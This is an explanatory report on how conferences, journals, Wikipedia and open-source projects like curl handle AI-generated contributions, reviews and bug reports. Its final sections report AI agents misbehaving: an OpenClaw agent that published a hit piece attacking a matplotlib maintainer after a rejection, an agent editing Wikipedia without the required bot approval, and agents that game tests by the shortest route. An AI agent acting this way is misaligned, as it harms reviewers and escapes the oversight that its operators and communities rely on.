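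The guideline's conditions are about whether someone used AI, but this calculation depends on how many of their edits are wrong. Editors could estimate this by first checking 20 of the 200 edits, which would take five hours. If twelve are faulty, they can justifiably remove the rest without checking them. If only one is, they should probably check the rest individually.

Without presumptive removal, the edits might not be checked at all, because nobody has 50 hours to spend on one person's edits. Since only restored text has to be checked, volunteers spend time only on text that somebody wants to keep. This works for articles with attentive readers. But if an accurate page about a small village is deleted after five days, the people who would have missed it may never learn that they could have saved it.

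### Conferences

Machine-learning conferences have punished both authors and reviewers. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, one policy for reviewers banned language models and the other allowed them for limited purposes, such as polishing a review. The organisers assigned the strict policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either was fine.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under the strict policy used a model anyway, in 795 reviews. The organisers caught them by placing hidden marks in the papers that left traces in model-written reviews, and a person confirmed every case. The organisers deleted the reviews. If authors had designated one of these reviewers in return for having their own paper considered, the organisers also rejected that paper. They rejected 497 papers, about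 2% of submissions, linked to 398 reviewers.

The penalty did not depend on the quality of the reviews or the rejected papers. Agarwal and colleagues state that they did not judge the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that if a reviewer breaks the AI policy, every paper they have submitted with co-authors can be rejected, regardless of merit. That is hard on a student whose supervisor broke a promise, but the reviewers had agreed to the rule, and the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

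The other 108 reviewers had no active submission tied to their reviewing, so they lost no paper. They may have cared about their standing, but the conference had little else to take from them. Agarwal and colleagues concede that their method was easy to evade and caught only the most careless reviewers. They hoped that strong action would remind people of the importance of trust. Their figures cover only past violations, so they aren't evidence of whether fewer reviewers will use models next year.

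The organisers of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, also used detection tools in 2026, but only to decide which papers to look at. They rejected papers when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence of invented references or extensive undisclosed AI writing. Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references also risked having their own papers rejected.

NeurIPS, another large conference, relied more heavily on a detector in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and asked for evidence that people had contributed substantially to another 123. The organisers tested the detector before acting, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, about eight of the 178 rejections would be mistakes. Asking for evidence in the less certain cases is a sensible way to limit such mistakes,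 because an honest author may have notes and earlier drafts.

Invented references still reach publication. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all the papers published at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. About half were from the most recent meeting.

### Retractions

Journal editors can correct or retract a paper after publication. In May 2026 the British Educational Research Association (BERA) removed 19 papers, and the independent researcher Stephen Vainker has asked it to retract more that contain suspected AI-generated references. BERA has said that a faulty reference doesn't always indicate AI use. Its editors decide case by case whether to reject a paper or ask for corrections.

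Many more published papers have the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to The Next Web, the study found that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate a far higher number, 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. They estimated how far unmatched references exceeded the normal rate, without identifying each invented one, which probably explains much of the gap.

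Journals could catch more invented references before publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented ones remained in the published version.

Researchers disagree about whether an invented reference justifies a retraction. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, thinks it does, even when the author made an honest mistake, because readers can no longer trust the rest of the paper. Miller considers a reference that obviously doesn't exist less harmful than a real one that doesn't support the claim. Miller seems right about the reference itself, but Sanders is concerned with the rest of the paper. One bad entry in a list of 60 is weaker evidence against the rest of the paper than 20 bad entries would be, so BERA's practice of considering the number of errors is reasonable.

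Sanders also points out that retractions are meant to correct the literature, not to punish. In practice they increasingly do both. India's main research funder will soon require applicants to declare recent retractions. Sholto David, who investigates research misconduct, worries that penalising institutions for retractions would discourage universities from retracting their own bad research. Wikipedia's guideline avoids some of this problem by letting people admit to AI use and agree to a clean-up, which doesn't require a block.

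### A warning or a ban for the first offence

Miller compares citing an invented reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit, which deserves a ticket. Vainker thinks a one-year ban should be the minimum. For comparison, Grove mentions two American lawyers whom an appeals court suspended for six months after they repeatedly filed documents citing invented cases. arXiv's ban is twice as long and applies to a first offence, though a banned researcher can still publish in journals.

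Stack Exchange's moderators have warned people before suspending them since the 2023 settlement. Whether warning first is better than an immediate ban depends mostly on how many offenders would stop after a warning. Suppose a preprint server catches 100 authors for the first time. Those who would stop after a warning each write two sound papers in the next year. The others each write five more bad papers, and the server bans them if it catches them again. The table shows the results of each approach.

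| Authors who would continue after a warning | Sound papers kept out by an immediate ban | Bad papers posted after a warning, if the server catches 20% | Bad papers posted after a warning, if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 | 13 | 5 |
| 20 | 160 | 54 | 19 |
| 50 | 100 | 134 | 48 |

If there are 20 persistent offenders and each bad paper has a 20% chance of being caught, the ban is justified only if posting a bad paper does at least about three times as much harm as keeping out a sound one. If there are 50 offenders, the ban is justified even if posting a bad paper does slightly less harm than keeping out a sound one. arXiv could estimate the number of persistent offenders from its records of authors who submitted again after being rejected for invented references before May.

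The example leaves out deterrence. If authors know that a first offence brings only a warning, a careless author can wait for that warning before starting to check their work. A server could reduce this effect by rejecting the paper and examining the author's next few submissions closely, which would delay the author somewhat without shutting them out for a year.

Appeals matter more when the first penalty is severe. arXiv's moderators consider appeals, and one over an invented reference should be quick to settle. A detector's score is much harder to rebut, so it is a poor basis for an immediate ban. Wikipedia's rule that removal must wait for an appeal also makes sense, because waiting a week is easier than restoring hundreds of edits after a successful appeal.

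Both approaches depend on the offender keeping the same name. arXiv's endorsement requirement and the value of a scientific reputation make it hard for a researcher to start again under a new name, so a warned author who offended again would be identifiable as a repeat offender. arXiv therefore needs immediate bans less than projects where a banned person can open a new account, even though its authors have the most to lose from a ban.

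## What closer review catches

Limits and bans determine who may contribute, but reviewers still have to find the faults in the work that arrives. How many they find depends largely on how much effort each one takes to find. If a code change leaves out a file the program needs, an automated build will fail within minutes. A feature nobody needs may pass every test, and the maintainers may regret accepting it only years later, when they are still repairing it.

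The table lists four common errors, starting with the cheapest to find.

| Error | How a project finds it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Broken build or missing reference | Software builds the code or looks up the reference | Minutes of computer time |
| Wrong code that a test can expose | Someone writes a test, or runs the contributor's | Some skill, then computer time |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Someone reads the source | Minutes or hours for each claim |
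| Bad judgement about what the project needs | Someone who knows the project and its users thinks it over | Time from the few people who can do this |

The order is approximate. A bug that appears once in a million runs can take far longer to find than a misused source.

### Broken builds and missing references

If a code change sent to curl calls a function that doesn't exist, it fails the project's automated jobs and no person has to read it. A security report is mostly prose, so its author can still submit one that describes such a function.

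In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) showed a report in which the faulty function did not exist, the debugging session was made up, and the crash did not happen. Searching curl's code for the function's name would have exposed the report in seconds, but no automated job did this, and the security team took every report seriously. In 2025, Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. Eight bad reports had arrived in the previous week, which implies 12 to 96 hours of work. Some of these people might have only three hours a week for curl.

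The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, in May 2025 Stenberg added a checkbox that required people to declare AI use, but it didn't help. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none were vulnerabilities. Curl ended its bounty at the end of that month.

Computers can also look up references, yet the *Lancet* study showed that thousands of published papers contain invented ones. Referees presumably focus on the argument and assume the references are real.

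Automatic checking would catch many of these but would also raise false alarms. Judging by Zhao and colleagues' figures, their software initially failed to match about 1.15% of real references. At that rate, an honest paper with 50 references would have about a 44% chance of at least one unmatched reference, so a journal that automatically rejected papers with unmatched references would turn away many honest authors. It could instead ask authors to supply a link or a scan for each unmatched reference when they submit. Honest authors could usually do this in a few minutes, and referees would see far fewer invented references.

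### Wrong code that a test can expose

When curl ended its bounty, it also began taking security reports on GitHub instead of HackerOne. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called that move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024 or slightly more.

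When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had in fact stopped paying for reports, which probably put off some people hoping for easy money, but that can't explain why the number of reports doubled. Maintainers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. His poll was informal, but better tools seem to be the main reason.

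Better reports still meant more work. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025 and confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities. At the new rates, it would receive 200 over the same length of time and confirm about 30. It would also have 170 other reports to assess, up from 95. Roughly half of those 170 would describe ordinary bugs, which are worth fixing but don't need a security team. Willison quotes Stenberg as saying in May that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concerns about it.

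Stenberg wrote that by October, every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. Many came with a good reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the fault. Writing one used to be difficult work for a security researcher, but now takes "a prompt or two". Reproducers are useful to reviewers because they are hard to fake. A reviewer can run one and see whether the program crashes, without relying on the report.

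The crash doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit it. In his October talk, Stenberg said that each issue takes hours to days to assess and that better reports take longer, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. He also quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

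GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried to do this sorting before maintainers saw anything. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The process had three steps, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026):

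1. A Microsoft security model scanned the code.
2. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers.

The hand checking took an average of about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in official releases.

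A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that it used to take 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. If there were 2,000 raw findings, the fewest that "thousands" could mean, reading them all would have taken the six projects at least 1,000 hours. Reading the 99 checked reports at the same speed would take about 50 to 100 hours. The checked reports are probably easier to read, but the saving is large even if they aren't.

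The 55 fixes are a minimum for the number of correct reports, since maintainers may not have got to the rest. They don't show how many real vulnerabilities the researchers discarded by mistake. Someone could estimate that by thoroughly examining a random sample of the discarded findings. Somebody also has to pay the researchers. The software in the pilot is downloaded more than 20 billion times a month, so a couple of days per project is easy to justify, but nobody is likely to fund the same work for a library with one maintainer and a few hundred users.

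The same Microsoft group also used its AI system on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes and 33 officially numbered vulnerabilities from the 59 reports. Projects differ in which bugs they classify as vulnerabilities, so these counts don't show that the reports were several times as accurate as those curl receives.

A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the GitHub pilot, said that the bottleneck was now fixing vulnerabilities, not finding them. AI can write fixes too, but they are less reliable than its bug reports. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an October interview with a co-author of a study on AI-generated patches for vulnerabilities. The study's main result was that half of the patches didn't work. Security patches are unusually hard to test because even when a test shows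 that one known attack no longer works, a slightly different attack might still succeed.

AI code does better on ordinary tasks. Microsoft found that in one of its projects, 67.9% of pull requests by GitHub's Copilot coding agent succeeded, compared with 87.1% of those by Microsoft employees. These rates are hard to compare because people chose which tasks to give the agent, and its pull requests tended to be narrower.

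### AI agents as first reviewers

Some maintainers now have AI agents examine a contribution before reading it themselves. Vercel, a web-hosting company, does this for its AI SDK, an open-source toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and review it. A person then decides whether to merge the fix. Vercel's *Building a software factory for AI SDK* states that riskier changes need deeper human review.

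Four weeks later, according to MacManus, the agents were writing 25 to 35% of the project's merged pull requests and closing 70 to 80% of its issues. These figures measure output rather than accuracy, since a valid issue closed by mistake counts the same as a solved one. Vercel could roughly estimate the error rate by counting reopened issues and reverted fixes.

The maintainers of Astro, a tool for building websites, have their agents ask the person who reported a bug to confirm that the proposed fix works before a maintainer looks at it. This check needs neither a maintainer nor another model. The reporter is well placed to notice whether the problem has gone away, but not whether the fix has broken something else.

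Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he explains that he runs two AI reviews, using models from different companies, before reading a contributor's patch line by line. These reviews routinely find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace, and he uses them on his own code too. According to *Daniel's week, December 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), AI tools also review pull requests at curl, but a person still approves every contribution.

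These are maintainers' impressions, and measured error rates would be more useful. Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests are faulty and a maintainer working alone notices half of them, so ten get through. If an AI reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones first, leaving six, and the maintainer still notices half of those, only three get through. But if the AI reviewer and the maintainer both miss the faults that look most convincing, as many as six get through. That is still better than ten, provided the maintainer keeps reading as carefully as before.

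False alarms matter too. If the AI reviewer also objects to 20% of the 80 sound pull requests, it raises 16 mistaken objections alongside its 14 correct ones. A maintainer can dismiss a mistaken objection fairly quickly, but a newcomer may not know they are allowed to and might rewrite good code to satisfy the reviewer.

Projects could measure both kinds of error by running an AI reviewer on past pull requests, some that turned out to contain a bug and some that caused no trouble, and counting its misses and false alarms. The pull requests would have to be recent, because a model may have learned about older bugs from its training data.

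### Real sources that don't support the claim

Automated tests are little help in reviewing an encyclopedia article. When Wiki Education audited articles from its programmes for new editors, its staff ran all 3,078 new articles that participants had written since 2022 through the detector Pangram. It flagged 178 (5.8%), none from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the text of the flagged articles.

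*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two thirds of the flagged articles, at least 119, failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Invented sources, the expected problem, appeared in only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12.

A program that looked up each reference would have caught the 12 articles with invented sources but passed at least 107 others that failed verification. Other volunteers also had trouble seeing the problem. When Wiki Education proposed deleting some of the worst articles, other editors removed several of the deletion notices, even though the content was entirely made up.

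A claim that fails verification may still be true, because the model may have learned it from one source and cited another. Citing the wrong source is still a serious fault on Wikipedia, where readers are supposed to be able to check what they read. The audit covered only flagged articles, so it doesn't show how often newcomers who write their own text misuse sources. The models that wrote these articles are well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

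After the audit, Wiki Education began running participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they were made, and emailing anyone whose text it flagged. This produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, of which 314 concerned live articles and most of the rest concerned drafts and early exercises. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles, but only 5% did.

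Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of students' added content flagged by Pangram peaked in the spring of 2025 and had fallen to just above 10% by the middle of 2026. Wiki Education credits its training and emails, which is plausible, since the decline began in the term when it introduced them. But it admits that it has no good way of knowing how much AI text Pangram misses. Some students may have learned to disguise AI text instead of writing their own, which would also lower the flag rate.

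Wiki Education's way of handling flagged text may be more useful to other projects than the detector, Pangram. Staff remove the flagged text from the live article and ask the student to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph of the source that supports it. They don't treat a flag as proof of AI use, and if the student can support every claim, they allow the text back, whoever or whatever wrote it. Students whose own writing is flagged by mistake have to do some extra work, but they have a way to clear themselves.

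Review is also much faster when the student quotes the relevant source passage for each claim. Suppose an article contains 40 cited claims, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to find each source and passage. Checking everything would take nearly seven hours. If the passages are supplied and comparing each with its claim takes a minute, the whole article takes 40 minutes. A dishonest student could have a model invent the quotations, so the reviewer should look up a few. If a fifth of them are invented, checking five at random gives about a 67% chance of finding at least one.

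Some instructors found the same thing as Wiki Education's staff when they tried to verify text that their students insisted they had written themselves. In a 2026 survey, 87% of the respondents who had received alerts rated the alerts somewhat or very useful.

### Bad judgement about what a project needs

Tim Saucer, who works on the DataFusion query engine, received three pull requests in one day for the same problem. All three looked to him like unedited agent output, and he had to work out whether anyone had checked them. DataFusion needed at most one. Saucer (2026), in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, suspects that most people who send such work are inexperienced and trying to help. But he also uses agents, and writes, "I could have dropped that issue into an agent just as easily."

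Code can also work perfectly and pass its tests but still be no use to the project, if both the code and the tests were written for the wrong problem. Saucer finds that agents frequently solve the wrong problem, even when he uses some of the best models available.

Sometimes a contribution fixes a problem that doesn't exist. RedMonk describes how Steve Ruiz of tldraw used an AI script to turn his hasty notes into issues, some of which contained things the model had made up. He would have closed the bad ones, but contributors gave them to their own AI tools and sent him the resulting pull requests. The contributors had followed the issues correctly, so only someone who knew what Ruiz had meant could have spotted the mistake.

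De Icaza has had a better experience. He believes every pull request he receives represents a real problem that somebody ran into, and he finds this more useful than his own list of ideas, even if the code needs more work. He and Saucer probably attract different contributors. De Icaza describes people who use SwiftTerm in their own work and fix what gets in their way, while Saucer describes people who pick an open issue from a list and hand it to an agent. If this is the main difference between them, it supports Lamb's plan to give DataFusion's users priority.

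Security reports need judgement too, because someone has to decide whether a bug is serious. In the autumn curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November it received 45 findings at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports how the maintainers classified them:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
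| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, but was right to call it a vulnerability in only 11%. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its requirements for the lowest severity level. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality overall, but thought the scanner classified problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct method with one that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, so a maintainer who accepted that patch because of the other 44 reports would have made curl less secure.

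Users had never run into many of the problems. People usually report a bug because something went wrong while they were using curl, which is some evidence that the bug matters. Reports from an AI scan lack that evidence. Fixing such bugs does prevent future trouble, but by mid-November the maintainers still had eleven to fix, and Stenberg was considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial. Another 25 arrived in early December, all of the lowest severity, and the maintainers put them aside until after curl's next release.

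AI tools seem to do better when skilled people check the results before sending them. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits engineers at the security company Aisle with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than anyone else has found. The engineers used AI tools and also contributed dozens of code changes. Stenberg praises the accuracy of their findings, but the number of published vulnerabilities doesn't show what share of their reports were correct.

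curl has also tried to get more people to share the work of judging. Since 26 October it has asked people to post reports of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can comment on them or propose a fix. Its maintainers were close to their limit, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained, and they had been able to assess over 90% of past submissions quickly as falling below high severity. Attackers can read the public reports too, so curl still handles the serious ones in private. When the maintainers decide that a public report describes only an ordinary bug, they relabel it and volunteers can start work on it straight away.

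### What better AI does to old checks

De Icaza found that early AI patches were fundamentally wrong or covered up a symptom without fixing its cause, but over the past year they have become roughly right. He warns that many agents still take the shortest route to passing a test without considering the rest of the library. Something similar happened with curl's security reports, which stopped citing invented functions but still showed a poor sense of what matters.

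It makes sense that the crudest errors would disappear first, because an agent can build the code, run the tests and look up its references before submitting, and try again if something fails. It has no similar way to find out whether a maintainer wants the feature.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how this affects a project's checks. Automatic checks find every error in the first two rows and none in the others.

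| Errors per 1,000 contributions | Weaker models | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| Broken builds and missing references | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong code that a test exposes | 100 | 30 |
| Faults that need close reading | 60 | 50 |
| Bad judgement | 40 | 40 |
| All errors | 400 | 130 |
| Errors left for people to find | 100 | 90 |

The error rate falls by two thirds, but the catch rate of the automatic checks falls from 75% to 31%, so people have almost as many errors to find as before. If better models also double the number of contributions, people will have 180 errors to find. The checks work as well as they did, and a project that switched them off would soon have broken builds again, but people can infer less about a contribution from the fact that it passes.

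curl may have reached this stage in the autumn. Its 200 automated jobs were still running, but in October Stenberg reported a steep rise in pull requests made with AI, some of them not very good. curl responded by reducing the number that any one contributor can have open to two, whether or not they use AI. When a contributor doesn't understand their own change, no automated job detects it, and a reviewer finds out by asking them questions.

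The same tools have also brought curl useful help. By 21 November 2026, it had merged code from over 200 people that year, more than in any previous year, according to *Daniel's week, November 21, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Only fourteen people had ten or more changes merged that year, and five of them were newcomers. Stenberg thinks AI gives many of these contributors the help and confidence they need. He now spends more of his time reviewing their work, but considers this worthwhile because the team is growing. Stricter limits on newcomers might have saved him that time, but curl might also have lost some of those five.

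Rules that rely on crude errors as evidence will also weaken. Wikipedia's speedy deletion of AI articles and arXiv's one-year ban both depend largely on leftover chatbot text or invented references. If tools remove these automatically, both rules will catch fewer careless authors, even if nobody becomes more careful. Wiki Education's request for supporting quotations doesn't have this weakness, because it tests whether the source supports the claim.

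Projects could also ban more AI work outright, but that turns away sound contributions. De Icaza recently offered Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in its own product. He disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its AI rules. It was one of 60 to 80 improvements his team has made to its own copy of the engine, and he says that teams like his will keep such fixes to themselves. He understands why a project of Godot's size wants to protect its reviewers. But months of use in a real product might have shown the reviewers whether the fix worked, which they could not learn by checking how he wrote it.

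## Rules and incidents involving AI agents that contribute on their own

Wikipedia's editors had to decide how to supervise automated programs long before language models could write an article. An early one, Rambot, appeared in 2002, according to The Stanford Daily's *Wikimedia explains combating AI in HAI seminar*. Editors call a program a bot if it makes changes without a person deciding on each one. Most bots follow fixed rules and don't use a language model, but an AI agent that edits by itself is also a bot.

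### How a bot gets permission to edit

Wikipedia's bot policy sets out a probation for machines. In the English edition's version from 2024, it has eight steps:

1. **Operator.** A person takes responsibility for the bot. They should be an editor in good standing who has experience with the kind of work the bot will do. The bot's user page must clearly identify their account, and they have to repair any damage.
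2. **Task.** The operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do, and links to discussions showing that editors want it done.
3. **Discussion.** Anyone can comment. The decision belongs to the Bot Approvals Group, whose members have experience writing and running bots.
4. **Trial.** The group usually authorises a short trial. The operator supervises it, reviews the edits and fixes the mistakes. If problems arise, the group can extend the trial.
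5. **Approval.** This covers only the stated task. The operator can make small fixes later, but a new task usually needs a new request.
6. **Flag.** An official marks the account as a bot. Its name should also make this obvious, usually by ending in "Bot".
7. **Speed limit.** A bot normally makes no more than twenty edits a minute. Unless its task is urgent, it should run slowly enough for people to review its work.
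8. **Blocking.** Any administrator can immediately block an account that runs an automated task without approval, or that departs from the approved task.

The bot flag marks an account as automated, but it also reduces scrutiny, because the feed of recent changes hides flagged bots' edits by default. Checking every edit would be impractical anyway. A bot making twenty edits a minute makes 1,200 an hour, and a volunteer who spent 15 seconds on each would need five hours to check them.

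A bot that gets 3% of its edits wrong has about a 22% chance of completing a 50-edit trial without a mistake, if its errors are independent. At full speed, it would then make 36 faulty edits an hour. Simple programs tend to have systematic faults, such as damaging every page that contains a table, and a trial is more likely to catch these.

The policy also normally bars unsupervised bots from correcting spelling or grammar, because these corrections depend on context and a bot would "correct" misspellings in quotations. Editors make exceptions if the operator can show that the bot will make no such mistakes, or if the community has agreed to let the task run unsupervised.

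The people who approve bots need vetting too. In 2007 an editor complained that Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had become a self-enforcing bureaucracy, and Wikipedia experimented with letting any experienced bot operator join. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that the experiment ended after a self-nominated member wrongly gave a bot speedy approval. Candidates now face a seven-day public discussion.

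### ClueBot NG and its error rate

ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia, was approved in 2010. Its task is narrow, but recognising vandalism takes judgement, and the bot uses a neural network to do it. It therefore needed the exception for tasks with an error rate the community accepts. The policy also treats reverting vandalism as urgent, so the bot doesn't have to wait for people to keep up.

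The bot's operators publish its error rate on its user page. They originally allowed it to wrongly undo up to 0.25% of good edits, and at that setting it caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the limit to 0.1%, which reduced the catch rate to about 40%. If 500 of every 10,000 edits are vandalism, the change means that the bot wrongly undoes about 10 good edits instead of 24 but misses another 75 acts of vandalism, or about five for each good edit spared. That trade-off is reasonable because human patrollers can still catch the vandalism that the bot misses, while a newcomer whose first edit disappears may not come back.

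Four breakdowns in the first half of 2011, each lasting days or weeks, provided some evidence of the bot's value. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that bad edits stayed up almost twice as long during these breakdowns, although people eventually undid them.

### Whether good bots fight

The best-known criticism of Wikipedia's bots is *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2017), which counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, bots undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times each, while humans undid other humans' edits an average of 3 times each, partly because bots make far more edits.

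Geiger and Halfaker disputed that these edits were fights. For their reply, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they read the bots' edit summaries, learned what each bot was for, and used software to classify the cases. They found that the overwhelming majority were routine, often cooperative work.

When an editor renames an article, a bot updates the redirects, which are old links that forward readers to it. If someone later changes the name back, another bot updates the redirects again, restoring their earlier wording. A program that compares page versions will count the second update as one bot undoing another's work, even though both bots did what editors wanted.

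Geiger and Halfaker are more convincing because they looked at what the bots were doing. Their result suggests that approved bots rarely conflict with each other. It doesn't show how many bad bot edits other bots fail to undo. Neither study compared approved bots with unapproved ones, so the approval process may only partly explain why conflict is rare.

### Rules for language-model agents in late 2026

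On Wikipedia, an AI agent that edits without approval breaks the bot policy, and one that writes article text also breaks the March 2026 guideline. An operator can't easily get around the guideline by seeking approval, because approved bots must follow Wikipedia's guidelines too. In principle, the Approvals Group could approve an agent for a task other than writing, if editors wanted that task done.

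The 2024 version of the bot policy does not mention language models, and editors disagreed about whether it was enough. In February 2026 they began a discussion that drew over 140 comments within weeks, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about the site. Some pointed to an existing rule on "bot-like editing", which lets editors stop careless mass editing without first determining whether a person or a program is responsible. Others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a human, without the speed and volume that used to reveal bots.

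Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that agents could alert editors to niche news they might otherwise miss, but said, "We would not let it edit directly". Volunteers set the rules, so this is only his opinion. His suggestion would avoid most of the approval problem because a person would still make each edit.

Rules vary more among software projects. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in January 2026 that bans agents from acting in its online spaces without human approval. The Linux kernel's rule that a person must sign for AI-assisted code resembles the operator step but doesn't require a trial or a defined task. Most of the AI policies that Hora and colleagues classified require a high level of human involvement, so an unsupervised agent can't comply with those either.

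Projects without a written AI policy have no rule on agents. GitHub's cap on open pull requests partly limits agents in these projects, but only when GitHub can identify an agent's owner. An agent that registers its own account would presumably get its own limit. GitHub's count of agent-drafted pull requests doesn't show how many came from unsupervised agents.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

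In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate agents with little supervision. The agent then published an article that defended its code and accused Shambaugh of discrimination and hypocrisy. It later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

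In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh says he closed the pull request because an AI agent had submitted it, without finding that the code was wrong. Matplotlib required a person who understood each change to be involved, and maintainers had reserved this task for human newcomers.

It was easy to tell that the contributor was an agent, because its own website described it as one, but harder to find out who operated it. Someone later contacted Shambaugh and said they had run the agent as a social experiment, but stayed anonymous.

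The first step of Wikipedia's process, naming the operator, would have made the most difference here. Shambaugh would have had someone to ask for the article's removal, and the operator would have had a reason to read it before publication. The task step would have helped less. Permission to submit code doesn't cover writing about the people who review it, but matplotlib had no control over what the agent published outside the pull request. A trial might have missed the problem, since the agent attacked a maintainer only after a refusal, and a trial that went well would have included none.

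Matplotlib could block the account and GitHub could suspend it, but neither would hinder an anonymous operator much, because they could register another. The project's review kept the unwanted code out, but the reviewer was harmed. None of the measures discussed so far, from disclosure tags to caps, protects reviewers from retaliation.

The AI Weirdness post *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* argues that anyone who lets an agent deal with people unsupervised risks harassing them, and that calling it a social experiment makes it worse. It also suggests that companies might have to stop offering such tools. That would be hard to achieve with software that people can run themselves, so projects will probably have to deal with some anonymous agents anyway.

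### An unapproved agent on Wikipedia

In the first week of March, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia and created several articles, mainly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing style as an AI model's and flagged the account on 6 March. It replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude. An administrator blocked it for running without the approval that the bot policy requires.

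In *The Interrogation*, a later post on the agent's blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block fair because nobody had applied for approval, but complained that editors had barely discussed the edits and had instead asked who was behind the account. The agent described its edits as "cited and accurate" (quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*, 2026). Even if they were, the block was justified under the policy, which quotes an editor's comparison of bot approval to a driving licence, as people who drive without one can get into trouble however well they drive.

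Editors particularly wanted to know whether the operator had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or the agent had decided to on its own. According to the agent, its operator had assigned the general task, and it had chosen the articles and made the changes without asking. The distinction does not matter under the bot policy, which makes the operator responsible for everything the bot does. This rule makes sense for agents because outsiders can rarely find out what instructions an agent received. For example, the agent blogged about its experience, and its operator, Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive at a financial firm, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it do so.

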